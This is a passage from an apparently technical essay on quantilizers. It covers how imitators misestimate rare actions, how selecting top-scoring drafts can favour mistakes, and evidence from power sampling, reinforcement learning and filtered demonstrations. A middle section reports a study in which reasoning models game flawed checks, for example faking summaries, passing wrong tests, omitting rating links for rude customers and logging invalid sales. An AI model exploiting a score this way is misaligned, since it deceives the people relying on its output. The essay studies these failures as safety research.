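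An underestimate could still become a safety problem in two ways. First, someone who wants the puzzle solved may reduce α to one in a million, and hidden harm can then grow a millionfold without violating the guarantee. Second, an underestimated action fills less of the selection, which leaves room for other actions. Suppose a plain apology with a replacement scores highest at the help desk and an imitator mistake scores second. If the imitator gives the apology its correct probability of 30%, the apology fills the whole top 1% and the mistake is never selected. If the imitator gives it 0.5%, half of the selection goes to lower-ranked actions, starting with the mistake.

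### Confident or broad in unfamiliar situations

The imitator may have no relevant data when the first letter about a garden shed arrives. Two kinds of imitator then make very different errors.

*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied neural networks that imitate movements, such as a robot hand opening a door. For each situation, the network outputs a bell curve over possible movements. The curve should be wider in situations unlike the demonstrations, but the networks narrowed it almost to a point. It became narrower as training continued, because the demonstrations didn't constrain it in those situations. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that accounts for distance from the data, gave wide curves in the same situations.

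Suppose the help desk's score rises with the size of the refund, and both kinds of imitator predict a mean refund of about 40 dollars for the shed. The standard deviation is one dollar for the overconfident imitator and 100 dollars for the broad one. The top 1% of a bell curve averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so a quantilizer sampling from that top 1% would refund an average of about 43 dollars with the overconfident imitator and about 307 dollars with the broad one.

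The overconfident imitator may still be badly wrong, because 40 dollars could be absurd for a shed in a pond. But that error exists before selection, which barely changes it. If every draft is a mistake, the enrichment factor is exactly 1. The broad imitator reflects its ignorance more accurately, and so gives the quantilizer unusual actions to pick from. The Bayesian imitator of Cohen and colleagues is also broad in this way.

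Developers have good reasons to want an imitator that covers a broad range of actions. In *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) train robots to imitate people, then improve them by trial and error. They prove that in some tasks an ordinary imitator omits actions the demonstrator sometimes takes, and that later practice with that imitator, however long, can't be relied on to find them. They instead train on all the behaviours that the demonstrations don't rule out, weighted by plausibility. In simulations and on real robots, the broader imitators improved faster and performed no worse at the start.

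The simplest case shows how this works. If there are k possible actions and the imitator initially regards all ways of distributing probability among them as equally plausible, its average estimate after n demonstrations is

q(a) = (number of times a occurred + 1) / (n + k)

Suppose there are 100 possible offers. After 1,000 letters about scratched tables in which the clerks used 20 of them, the 80 unused offers together get 80/1,100, or about 7%, of the probability. After ten letters about sheds in which they used five, the 95 unused offers get 95/110, or 86%. If the clerks would never make most of those offers, most of the drafts about sheds are mistakes. The enrichment factor is then close to 1 however the mistakes score, since it can't exceed 1/0.86, but the drafts are still unreliable.

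Wagenmaker and colleagues aim for an imitator that gives every action at least a fixed fraction γ of the demonstrator's probability, so that sampling any of the demonstrator's actions takes at most 1/γ times as many attempts as the demonstrator would need. This lower bound on the density ratio protects against underestimates. But a quantilizer's safety depends on an upper bound, and a method that raises the lower bound by spreading probability widely will tend to raise the highest ratios too.

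### Whose tail it is

In an online discussion of quantilizers, one reader doubted that an imitator's unlikely outputs contain much information about people. The reader argued that a very good model of a person would predict the person's next action almost with certainty, and that a less good model's departures from that prediction reflect the learning algorithm more than the person.

The arithmetic supports the reader when the clerk is very predictable. Suppose a clerk sends the standard apology 99.99% of the time, and the imitator copies the remaining 0.01% correctly but also puts 0.1% on replies of its own. Ten out of eleven unusual drafts are then the imitator's own rather than the clerk's. Similarly, LeBrun and colleagues found that the models' underestimates were worse for artificial languages with less variety.

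Another participant replied that a person's choice among many possible plans often depends more on what happened to come to mind than on a judgement that the others were bad. A very good model could therefore vary the starting conditions and record how the choice changes. It could reorder the options, make the room slightly warmer or have the person think of a few random words first. The participant admitted that each of these changes can go wrong. For example, someone in a slightly warmer room may make a worse decision about whether to take a jacket.

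The reader's worry applies less to the help desk than to a quantilizer that imitates one careful expert, whose true distribution has a thin tail. The help desk's archive comes from many clerks with different habits, moods and knowledge, so even a perfect imitator that doesn't know which clerk is on duty has to spread its probability over what all of them might write.

### Adding a score to the artificial language

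LeBrun and colleagues' method would allow a direct test of the link, because it provides an exact value of p for every draft, which studies of real people lack. The shop could train a language model on its old correspondence and use this model in place of the clerks. It would sample a million letters from the model, train a new imitator on them and have the imitator write 100,000 drafts. It would then score the drafts, select the top 1% and compare log(q/p) inside and outside the selection.

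The imitator's overestimate on high-scoring drafts has to be compared with its overestimate on other drafts, not with zero, since the average over its drafts is positive anyway. Including the bottom 1% would help check whether any difference comes from high scores or just from rarity. The drafts compared must also be similar in length. An overestimate of 1% per word compounds to a factor of about 7 over 200 words, so a score that favours long letters would appear to favour errors.

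To calculate an enrichment factor, the shop could count any draft with a density ratio above 1,000 as a mistake. The stand-in would write such drafts at most once in 1,000 tries, because otherwise the imitator's probabilities for them would add up to more than one. Repeating the calculation with different scores and smaller values of α would show how much the factor depends on the score and whether it rises as selection gets stricter.

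No published study appears to have run this test. The chess experiment with the clock comes closest, but it reports average quality and blunder rates over all sampled moves, without isolating the highest-scoring ones. Chess researchers could run the test on common opening positions, which players reach so often that counting their moves gives a good estimate of p. But players memorize openings more than other parts of the game, so the results might not apply to the rest of it.

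One weakness of the artificial version, which its inventors acknowledge, is that a neural network is probably easier for another network to imitate than a person is, especially if the two networks have the same design. An enrichment factor near 1 would therefore leave open whether imitators of real clerks do worse, but a factor of 30 under such easy conditions would be strong evidence for the structural view.

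## Are a language model's best answers among its likely or its unlikely ones?

Until someone runs that test, the best evidence on where high scores fall comes from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Studies there mostly use base models, which are language models trained to predict text but not trained further to earn high scores. They are the largest imitators of people, and a quantilizer for open-ended work would probably sample from one. Mild selection is enough to find a base model's correct answers if they are among its likely outputs. Otherwise, the quantilizer has to select much harder, and it will also pick up any rare wrong answer that scores well.

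### The probability of a text and of an answer

Suppose a model writes a solution of 600 tokens and gives each token a probability of 80%. The whole text has a probability of about 1 in 10⁵⁸. The same model might still reach the correct answer in half its attempts, because there are very many ways to write a correct solution. So "likely" can refer to a particular text or to the final answer, and researchers measure the two differently.

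To measure how likely a text is under a language model, researchers add up the logarithms of its token probabilities and usually divide by its length, so that a long solution doesn't count as unlikely just for being long. They can then compare the scores of correct or selected texts with those of random ones.

For answers, they draw k samples per problem and record whether at least one is correct. This measure is called pass@k. If each sample has a chance c of being correct, then

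pass@k = 1 − (1 − c)^k

If a model produces a correct answer once in 1,000 samples on average, its pass@k is 12% for k = 128 and 64% for k = 1,024. A program that keeps the highest-scoring of k samples succeeds at the same rate, provided its score is never wrong. With the same score, a quantilizer succeeds with probability c/α, capped at 100%, where c is the chance that a single sample is correct. Here c is 0.1%, so the quantilizer succeeds 10% of the time if α is 1%.

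Both measures describe only the imitator's distribution, q, so people might hardly ever write a solution that is likely under the model.

### Favouring the more probable texts

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) asked whether a base model solves more problems when it produces its more probable texts more often. They aimed to raise the probability of every complete text to the fourth power and rescale, which turns probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% into 94%, 6% and 0.07%. Researchers call this kind of change sharpening.

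Lowering the temperature also sharpens the distribution, but one token at a time. Suppose 40% of an imitator's letters start with "Sorry" and all continue the same way, while 60% start with "Thank you" and continue in three equally common ways. Squaring the probabilities of the openings raises "Thank you" to 69%. Squaring the probabilities of the complete letters instead makes "Sorry" the more common opening, at 57%, because the most probable letter starts that way.

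No computer can list all possible texts, so Karan and Du's method, power sampling, only approximates this. It writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random point in the text so far, rewrites everything after it, and tends to keep the new version if it is more probable. It repeats the rewriting step ten times per block, which takes about nine times as much computation as ordinary sampling. The table shows the share of correct answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics. The last row is for the same model after reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers and so made them more probable.

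| Method | Competition mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling got these results without any score or answer key, which is good evidence that correct answers are among the more probable ones. Low temperature alone accounts for 19 points of the 25-point gain on MATH500, and it also helped the chess models outplay their teachers. Karan and Du also found that solutions from the model trained with reinforcement learning were concentrated at the very top of the base model's range of log-probabilities.

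The most probable texts of all, however, can be poor answers. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that existing samplers don't come close to the sharpened distribution they aim for. A simple method that kept the most likely partial solutions every 64 tokens did almost as well as a fast version of power sampling (70.0% against 70.6% on MATH500, with a general-purpose base model). When they trained this base model to match the sharpened distribution more closely, its answers became very short, because short texts have the highest total probability. The existing samplers avoid this problem because they approximate the distribution poorly.

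### Comparing answers to the same question

*Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a later paper with the same title as Karan and Du's, makes the general claim that among a base model's continuations of one prompt, the more probable ones tend to be correct more often. This is the relevant comparison for a quantilizer, which ranks replies to a single letter.

Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested whether a model's more probable answers are more often correct, using several model families and six benchmarks. Across different questions, they usually were. Among 32 answers to the same question, the correlation between probability and correctness was negative about as often as positive and averaged zero. MATH500 was the only benchmark where it averaged above zero.

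Both results can hold because questions differ in difficulty. Answers to easy questions tend to be both more probable and more often correct than answers to hard ones, so probability and correctness are correlated across questions even if they are unrelated within each one. Within a question, the correlation tended to be higher when more of the 32 answers were correct. But Zenn and Geiping drew these answers at a low temperature, so all of them were fairly likely, and the comparison gives little information about very unlikely answers.

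Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, describe one way sharpening can go wrong. Suppose the correct answer has three derivations, each with a probability of 15%, and a wrong answer has one with a probability of 25%. The correct answer is more likely overall, but raising each derivation's probability to the fourth power gives the wrong answer 72% of the total. When they took a majority vote over several answers, sharpening made the result worse in seven of nine settings, by up to 18.5 percentage points.

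Sharpening also helps less on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried power sampling on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students. With the base model Qwen3-4B, power sampling solved 9.6% of the 2024 problems and 13.8% of the 2025 problems. Always taking the most likely next token solved 16.7% and 13.3%, and reinforcement learning raised both figures to about 23%. These results suggest that the best answers to these problems are not simply the more probable ones.

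### What reinforcement learning adds

In theory, reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the base model leads to

new probability ∝ q(a) × exp(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). Going from one correct answer in 1,000 to one in two takes a factor of 999. In this ideal case, an answer that is impossible under the base model stays impossible.

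In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues argue that actual training also mostly brings out answers that the base model already gives. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

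They also found that the trained model's solutions were among those the base model was most likely to write. This evidence is limited to two AIME problems with 16 solutions each. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a more direct count for easy problems. It reports 29 school-level problems that a base model got wrong with its most likely answer but got right after reinforcement learning. Before that training, the model solved every one of them within 64 samples, with an average success rate of 23.5% per sample.

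One published reply, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), proposes a version of the pass@k measure that also takes the reasoning into account, and argues that reinforcement learning does promote correct reasoning.

Another reply is a counterexample from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote puzzles in their own programming language, based on an old browser game about sorting robots. Their starting model, already trained to follow instructions, solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Given those 12,800 failures, its average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000. Rewarding only complete solutions taught it nothing, since it produced none. So the researchers first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, then switched to rewarding complete solutions.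 The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly, and the final model solved all the puzzles.

A quantilizer with α = 1% and the same starting model would solve fewer than one puzzle in 40. Reinforcement learning solved more because each round of training changed the distribution that the next round sampled from, whereas a quantilizer always samples from the same one.

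*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) reports both patterns in one experiment. The researchers trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what the training data covered. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate for one attempt on problems of that size, but never the rate for 128 attempts. On slightly longer problems, with 11 to 14 operations, it raised the rate for 128 attempts by up to 42 percentage points.

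In the same experiment, reinforcement learning transferred the skill to a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, when problems in that setting made up only 1% of the original data, even though they were all of the simplest kind. The skill did not transfer when they made up 0.1% or less.

### Correct answers that take hundreds of samples

For hard problems, pass@k indicates how rare correct answers are. The table shows results from *What RL Brings to Reasoning* for Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems.

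| Samples per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

Doubling the samples from 128 to 256 let the base model solve another 9% of the problems, so for many problems a correct answer appears only once in a few hundred samples. For more than a third of the problems, 256 samples were typically not enough. Yue and colleagues searched through 2,048 samples and found correct base-model solutions to the hardest problems of 2024.

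*Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, models the logarithm of the share of problems solved as

log(share solved) ≈ a × k^b

With a and b both negative, the share of problems solved keeps rising, but slowly. On any single problem, the chance of failure falls exponentially with more samples. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the slower average improvement to differences in success rates between problems. If every problem had a 50% chance of being solved per sample, only 0.1% would remain unsolved after ten samples. If the chances were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, 1/(k + 1) would remain unsolved after k samples, or 9% after ten. A long, slow rise therefore suggests that the correct answers to some problems are very rare.

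An answer can also be rare because of just a few of its tokens. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* describes a program that generates text with the base model but compares its top choice for each token with the trained model's. Where the two differ, the program uses the trained model's token. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way recovered 90.5% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, alone recovered 35%. An unlikely first word can thus lead to text that is likely from then on, as in the Mixtral experiment, where the agent established the silence in the first few turns.

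The mixed solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, so roughly 250 tokens in each were borrowed. None was the base model's first choice, so the base model gave each a probability of at most 50%, and all of them together at most 1 in 10⁷⁵. That figure greatly overstates how rare good solutions are, because three quarters of the replacements in a sample of successful solutions were ordinary changes of wording. But it helps explain why ranking whole solutions is inefficient when the improvement comes from many small choices.

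### Wrong answers that pass the check

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have a 23% chance of including the right one. Part of the base model's success over many attempts could therefore be luck. To check, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. Leaving out one ambiguous case, they found at least one sound solution for five of six AIME problems and for 24 of 25 school-level problems. This rules out luck as the main explanation for which problems the model can solve, but it doesn't show how many of the correct answers came from sound reasoning.

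A quantilizer needs that second number. Suppose one sample in 1,000 is a wrong solution that passes as correct, and every answer that passes gets the same top score. The table shows what happens at α = 1%.

| Correct solutions among all samples | Wrong ones among those that pass | Chance of selecting a wrong one that passes | Enrichment factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2 |
| 5% | 2% | 2% | 20 |
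| 0.1% | 50% | 10% | 100 |
| 0.001% | 99% | 10% | 100 |

In every row, the imitator makes the same mistake equally often, and the score is equally likely to rate a wrong solution highly. Only the frequency of correct solutions changes. Correct solutions crowd wrong ones out of the selection when they are common, but when they are rare, the enrichment factor reaches its maximum of 1/α. This supports the structural view for hard tasks and the contingent view for easy ones. The contingent view also requires a feature of the task that someone can measure in advance, and the frequency of correct solutions is one.

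The table depends just as much on how often a wrong answer passes. A computer-checked proof is very hard to fake, so wrong proofs almost never pass, and even extreme selection is fairly safe as long as the theorem is the one people wanted. Programs that must pass many tests are the next hardest to fake. A final number is easier to get right by luck, and a weak set of tests may accept a program that memorises the expected outputs. The help desk's formula is even easier to fool, because a customer who has just received an impossible promise is satisfied.

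### Harder selection against a learned reward

Developers often score open-ended answers with a reward model, a network trained on people's ratings to predict how they would rate an answer. Suppose true quality and the reward model's error both follow bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward is their sum. Suppose also that one draft in 1,000 is a mistake by the imitator, with quality −3 and reward 6.

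| Selected fraction α | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.2% | 5.4 | −0.3 |
| 0.1% | 6.0 | −2.9 |

The reward rises throughout, so someone who watched only the reward would keep selecting harder. True quality improves at first, then falls once the mistakes make up a large part of the selected answers. Without the mistakes, true quality would have kept rising at half the rate of the reward, so ordinary errors in the score waste effort but don't cause the decline.

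Huang and colleagues' theorem on best-of-N sampling predicts such a decline for imperfect scores in general. Khattar and colleagues saw one when they deliberately added errors to a robot's score.

### Exploits before and after reinforcement learning

If a flawed score rewards unwanted behaviour, training on scores may make a model more inclined to look for such behaviour elsewhere. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight tasks in which a model can score well by doing something its users don't want. In one, the model has to summarise an article, but the file is empty and a loose check accepts any summary in the right format. In another, a programming problem comes with a test that expects a wrong output. In a third, similar to the furniture shop example, a help desk program is supposed to give every customer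 a link for rating its service, and the exploit is to leave the link out more often for rude customers.

The researchers compared four pairs of models before and after training that used reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of exploits rose in every pair, by 32% to 170% of its earlier value. The average increase was larger on the programming tasks (301%) than on the other tasks (43%), possibly because the training included many programming problems. Part of the increase may also reflect greater ability, since some of the earlier models struggled to get far enough in the harder tasks to exploit anything.

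These results show that reinforcement learning makes exploits more common, but not how rare the exploits were in the imitator. An increase of 170% multiplies a rate by 2.7, so the earlier rate in that pair was at most 37%, and it could have been far lower. The paper calls three of the starting models non-reasoning models, and the fourth had already learned from examples of reasoning written by other models. The paper doesn't present any of them as a raw base model, so their rates may differ from those of a model that has only learned to predict text.

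The study didn't test people either, and some of the exploits are things that people do. In the sales task, both a model and a salesperson can reach the quota by recording a sale that doesn't count. If salespeople often do this, it is part of p and not an imitator mistake. To find out, we would need the exploit rates for people and for a raw base model on the same task. With those two rates and the share of exploits in the top fraction, we could calculate the density ratio and the enrichment factor. The task would also need honest successes common enough to compete for the top places, but in the sales task the valid sales can't reach the quota. A quantilizer that scored its drafts by whether they met the quota would therefore pick an exploit whenever its samples contained one.

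## Which sources of demonstrations weaken or break the link

If the quantilizer in the sales task learned from salespeople whose ordinary work met their quota, honest sales would compete with the exploits, even if the score and the selection method stayed the same. Developers who can't fix a flawed score can often choose whom the imitator learns from and which of their actions to include in its training data. These choices undermine different steps of the argument, and each has a drawback.

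### Experts who want what the score measures

The furniture shop could train its imitator only on clerks who want satisfied customers and have learned how to satisfy them. These clerks would often give the best replies, just as the strongest chess players often play the best moves, so the first step of the argument would fail. But this works only if the score includes nearly everything the clerks care about. If good clerks are also careful with the shop's money and the score doesn't account for that, they still avoid the highest-scoring replies.

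Experts can help with the second step too, because consistent behaviour is easier to learn. In *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh found that, across several sets of human demonstrations, imitators were often worse when actions in the same situation were less consistent. But experts may act on information that the imitator doesn't have, such as the time left on a chess clock. In *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025) point out that more demonstrations can't remove the uncertainty this causes.

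The larger problem is that some tasks have no experts. In *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, Song, Mittal and Jain (2026) asked skilled operators to steer robots through three delicate jobs, such as carrying a plate of eight round tomatoes without spilling any. The operators succeeded at most once in ten attempts. An AI coding agent then wrote guardrails, programs that limit the operator's commands (for example, how far the plate can tilt), and revised them after each batch of attempts. With the best guardrails, the operators succeeded in 70% to 90% of attempts.

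Successful actions thus went from rare to common in the data. But the robot learned the commands the guardrails output, which sometimes differed from the ones the person gave. The demonstrator distribution therefore depends on both the person and the guardrail program, and can be trusted only as far as the two together can be.

### Selecting before imitating

So far, the shop has trained its imitator on every letter and then selected among the imitator's drafts. It could instead score the clerks' letters, keep the top 1%, train a new imitator on those and send whatever it writes. The first step of the argument then fails, because the training data consists entirely of top-scoring letters.

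This order also prevents the score from selecting for the imitator's mistakes. No clerk ever promised free furniture for life, so none of the selected letters contain that promise. The new imitator may still produce it by mistake, but the shop sends it only as often as the imitator writes it, no matter how high it would have scored.

The price is data, since selection leaves only αn letters to learn from. Write m(n) for the share of mistakes among the drafts of an imitator trained on n letters. Selecting afterwards multiplies m(n) by the enrichment factor, while selecting first replaces it with m(αn). Selecting first therefore leads to fewer mistakes when

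m(αn) / m(n) < enrichment factor

Suppose the shop has 10,000 letters, α is 1%, and an imitator trained on all the letters makes mistakes 0.1% of the time. If the mistake rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of letters, an imitator trained on the best 100 makes mistakes 1% of the time, and selecting first is better if the enrichment factor is above 10. If the mistake rate is inversely proportional to the number of letters itself, the imitator trained on the best 100 makes mistakes 10% of the time. That equals the worst case for selecting afterwards, so selecting first has no advantage. A model that already writes good English and needs the letters only to learn the shop's habits would probably lose less accuracy from training on fewer letters.

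Selecting first does nothing about bad actions that people really take. If one clerk once gave the ruinous refund, that letter is probably among the best 100, and the refund's frequency rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Taylor's guarantee allows for this increase.

A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* observes that if the training data include scores, one can train on all the letters, instead of throwing some away, and ask the imitator for an outcome in the top 5%. Brandfonbrener and colleagues analysed this method, so their coverage bound applies to it.

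### Carey's three games

Carey tested quantilizers that select first, using recorded human play in three simulated games. A trajectory is one recorded attempt from start to finish. In each game, the score differed from what the designer wanted.

| Game | What the designer wanted | Score | Trajectories | Left at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Get a car out of a valley to the finish quickly | How far right the car was | 901 | about 9 |
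| Hopper | Keep a jumping robot upright and moving forward | Average forward lean | 3,835 | about 38 |
| Video Pinball | Earn points without trapping the ball between two bumpers | Points | 380 | about 4 |

Programs that learned to maximise the score exploited it in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than these programs by the designer's standard, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, and only when they selected the top 1%. Milder selection in Hopper made little difference, and in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

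Carey's description of the method gives selected fractions from 12.5% to 50%, but the results caption lists 50%, 25%, 10% and 1%. The caption is probably right, because the discussion also refers to the 1% result.

In theory, the method should have worked best in Video Pinball, the only one of the three games where the guarantee applies. The guarantee requires hidden costs to be small on average and the benefits left out of the score to be limited. Suppose some of the clerks' replies lose the shop 500 dollars, equally many bring in 500 dollars in future orders, and the formula measures neither. The average hidden cost is zero, but selection might keep only the losing replies. This can't happen in Video Pinball, because the score leaves out only a penalty.

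The shortage of data may explain why the results came out the other way. Four pinball games contain many frames, but they are little data for a network that has to play from screen images. Hopper had the most trajectories and was the only clear success. However, its score also suited human players, since those who leaned further forward tended to do better, and this could explain the success equally well. Because selection came before imitation, the experiments don't test whether an imitator's mistakes are concentrated among its own top-ranked samples.

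### Newer results on filtered data

Robotics researchers have since filtered demonstrations much less severely, with better results. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) estimated how each demonstration affected a robot's success rate and removed the least helpful. Each of their three simulated tasks began with 300 demonstrations. On a difficult two-armed task, fewer than a third were enough to beat a published imitator, and on a simple lifting task, about 15% were enough. On the third task, removing almost any demonstration made the robot worse.

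In *Learning from the Best*, Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026) kept the half of their demonstrations with the smoothest movements and report a 20% improvement on real robots. Hejna and colleagues favoured demonstrations whose actions varied overall but were predictable from the situation, which improved results on a standard benchmark by 5% to 10%. Both filters select for what an imitator can learn easily, so they work directly against the second step. A help desk's formula selects for satisfied customers, and the letters it keeps may not be easy to learn.

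Filtering by a stand-in for quality can also keep the wrong demonstrations. In *CUPID*, Agia and colleagues had a robot tuck a recycling bin under a shelf, using demonstrations in which people either slid the bin (two thirds of them) or lifted it into position first. They then shifted the weight inside the bin so that sliding no longer worked, and the robot trained on all the demonstrations failed every time. Filters based on consistency rated the lifting demonstrations lower because they varied more, and the resulting robots kept sliding. *CUPID*'s filter used the outcomes of 25 trial runs with the altered bin, and the robot then succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts. The imitator copied people accurately throughout, but the consistency filters didn't measure whether the method it copied still worked.

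Discarding failures doesn't always help. Song and colleagues found that robots learned more from successes and partly failed attempts together than from successes alone. However, the successes-only dataset was smaller, and guardrails still limited what the robots could do when deployed.

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, explain why imitating filtered data works at all. The success rate of a new model is the old model's average of

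(new probability / old probability) × success

where success is 1 or 0. For any ratio u, 1 + ln u is never greater than u, so putting it in place of the ratio gives a lower bound on the success rate. Imitating only the successes maximises this bound. Selecting first is therefore a form of training on the score, and hidden costs matter to it for the same reasons. The derivation in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also assumes that the new model never does anything the source of the data would not do. An imitator mistake violates exactly that assumption.

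### New demonstrations where selection lands

The shop can collect new data where it needs them instead of reusing old data. A reader of the forum post *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* gives an example of a gap in the demonstrations. People steering a robot keep well away from a vase, so the robot has no demonstrations of what to do if it drifts too close. The standard remedy is to let the imitator act, record the situations it gets into, ask the demonstrators what they would do there, and retrain it.

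The benefit grows with the length of the task. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* reviews a result by Ross and Bagnell for an imitator that has an error rate of ε per action in the demonstrator's own situations. Over T actions, the limit on its errors is T²ε, because one error leads to unfamiliar situations, where the imitator makes more errors. A better training scheme reduces the limit to Tε if the imitator can usually recover. With 100 actions and an error rate of 0.1%, the limit falls from 10 errors to 0.1.

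This covers new situations but not rare actions in familiar ones. If clerks answer the scratched-table letter another 1,000 times, they will mostly apologise and offer a replacement, and only about ten of the replies will be in the top 1%. To learn about those rare replies, the shop has to show the clerks its selected drafts and ask which ones they would send. Every refusal corrects an overestimate, so this counteracts the third step.

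The correction lasts only while the target stays the same. Suppose the shop collects 10,000 approved letters like those in the top 1% and retrains the imitator, which now writes such letters routinely. If the shop then selects the top 1% again, it draws from what used to be the top 1 in 10,000. About 100 of the new letters are in that region, as many as the old archive had in the original top 1%. Each round of data covers the region of the last selection and leaves the next as thinly covered as before. The data adequately cover the letters the shop sends only when it stops selecting and sends the retrained imitator's letters as they come.

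### Feeding a model's better outputs back

*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* proposes training a model on human data first, then adding the model's own attempts to its training data instead of new human data. The developer always asks the model for a result at, say, the 95th percentile of those seen so far, so the target rises as the attempts improve. The post describes this as a form of quantilizer. It argues that, unlike a model trained only on human data, this one could get far beyond the best people.

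Tomek Korbak, a research scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, replied that the scores and the consequences of actions must come from outside the model. If the model generated those too, training it on its own samples would change nothing on average. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) lists STaR, ReST and ReST-EM as methods that train language models on their own outputs or another model's, sometimes after filtering. When a computer can check each answer reliably, this kind of training is unlikely to reinforce wrong answers that were scored as correct.

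If the score is flawed, each round of selection and training further increases the share of high-scoring mistakes. Suppose one draft in 10,000 is a mistake that outscores everything else, the developer selects the top 5% each round, and training reproduces the selected drafts exactly. The table also includes a version that follows the post's suggestion of always keeping a fixed share of human data, for example 50%.

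| Round | Mistakes among selected drafts, no human data kept | Mistakes among selected drafts, half human data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4% | 2% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

If half the data still comes from humans, the share of drafts that are mistakes grows tenfold per round instead of twentyfold. By the fourth round, a tenth of the drafts are mistakes, and they fill the entire top 5%.

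According to the post, bad behaviour could come to look normal to the model, but it should spread slowly enough for people to step in. The table partly supports this. Even in the slower version, someone who read 100 selected drafts in the second round would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one mistake. This check works for mistakes any clerk would recognise, such as a promise of free furniture, but is much less useful against mistakes that look like good work.

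### Varied demonstrations

The shop could also ask for variety from the start, either in the letters its clerks answer or in their replies. If it sends them invented letters about sheds in ponds and they reply as they normally would, the archive covers unusual situations and p remains trustworthy. If it tells them to write unusual replies, the archive gains rare actions but no longer records what the clerks think is right.

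The second kind of variety can be expensive. Suppose 1% of the archive is experiments that would each cost the shop 500 dollars if sent. The average harm in the archive is then 5 dollars per letter, and Taylor's limit at α = 1% is 500 dollars, so the guarantee would be worthless even if the imitator were perfect. Clerks can mark the experiments they wouldn't send, but then the shop is relying on their judgement of each letter, as it does when they review drafts.

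Even harmless variety can leave the data too sparse. Belkhale and colleagues found that a greater variety of situations did not always accompany higher success. For a robot whose movements have random noise, they derive a lower bound on the probability that a new situation resembles one in the data. In this bound, each demonstration's contribution is inversely proportional to the noise raised to the power of the number of dimensions, so in six dimensions, doubling the noise divides the contribution by 64. The DROID collection of 76,000 robot demonstrations from 13 institutions is among the largest and most varied, yet according to Hejna and colleagues, the developers of the robot model OpenVLA reduced its weight in training because it made results worse.

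*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, likewise concludes that demonstrations must cover the situations a robot will meet, but that coverage isn't enough if the demonstrations contain errors or clashing styles. For the help desk, it is better to vary the situations and keep the replies consistent.

### A list of approved actions

The shop could avoid imitation by writing 50 standard replies and drawing from them with equal probability. The base distribution is then known exactly, so the second and third steps don't apply. No reply can fall outside the list, and clerks can read the whole list in an afternoon.

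With 50 replies, selecting the top 2% means always sending the one with the highest score. This is full maximisation, which is tolerable only because people have checked every reply the program could choose. The program can't do better than the best of the 50, and it may have no suitable reply for an unusual case such as a shed in a pond.

Making the list more powerful brings the problem back in another way. If a letter has five parts and the shop writes ten versions of each, the program can compose 100,000 letters, more than anyone will read. Some will offer a refund, a replacement and a discount together, although each is reasonable alone. At the extreme, a list of every possible motor command for a robot has no imitation error either, but nearly all the commands just make the robot twitch. Finding a useful one requires selecting so strongly that the guarantee is meaningless.

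### An imitator that asks when unsure

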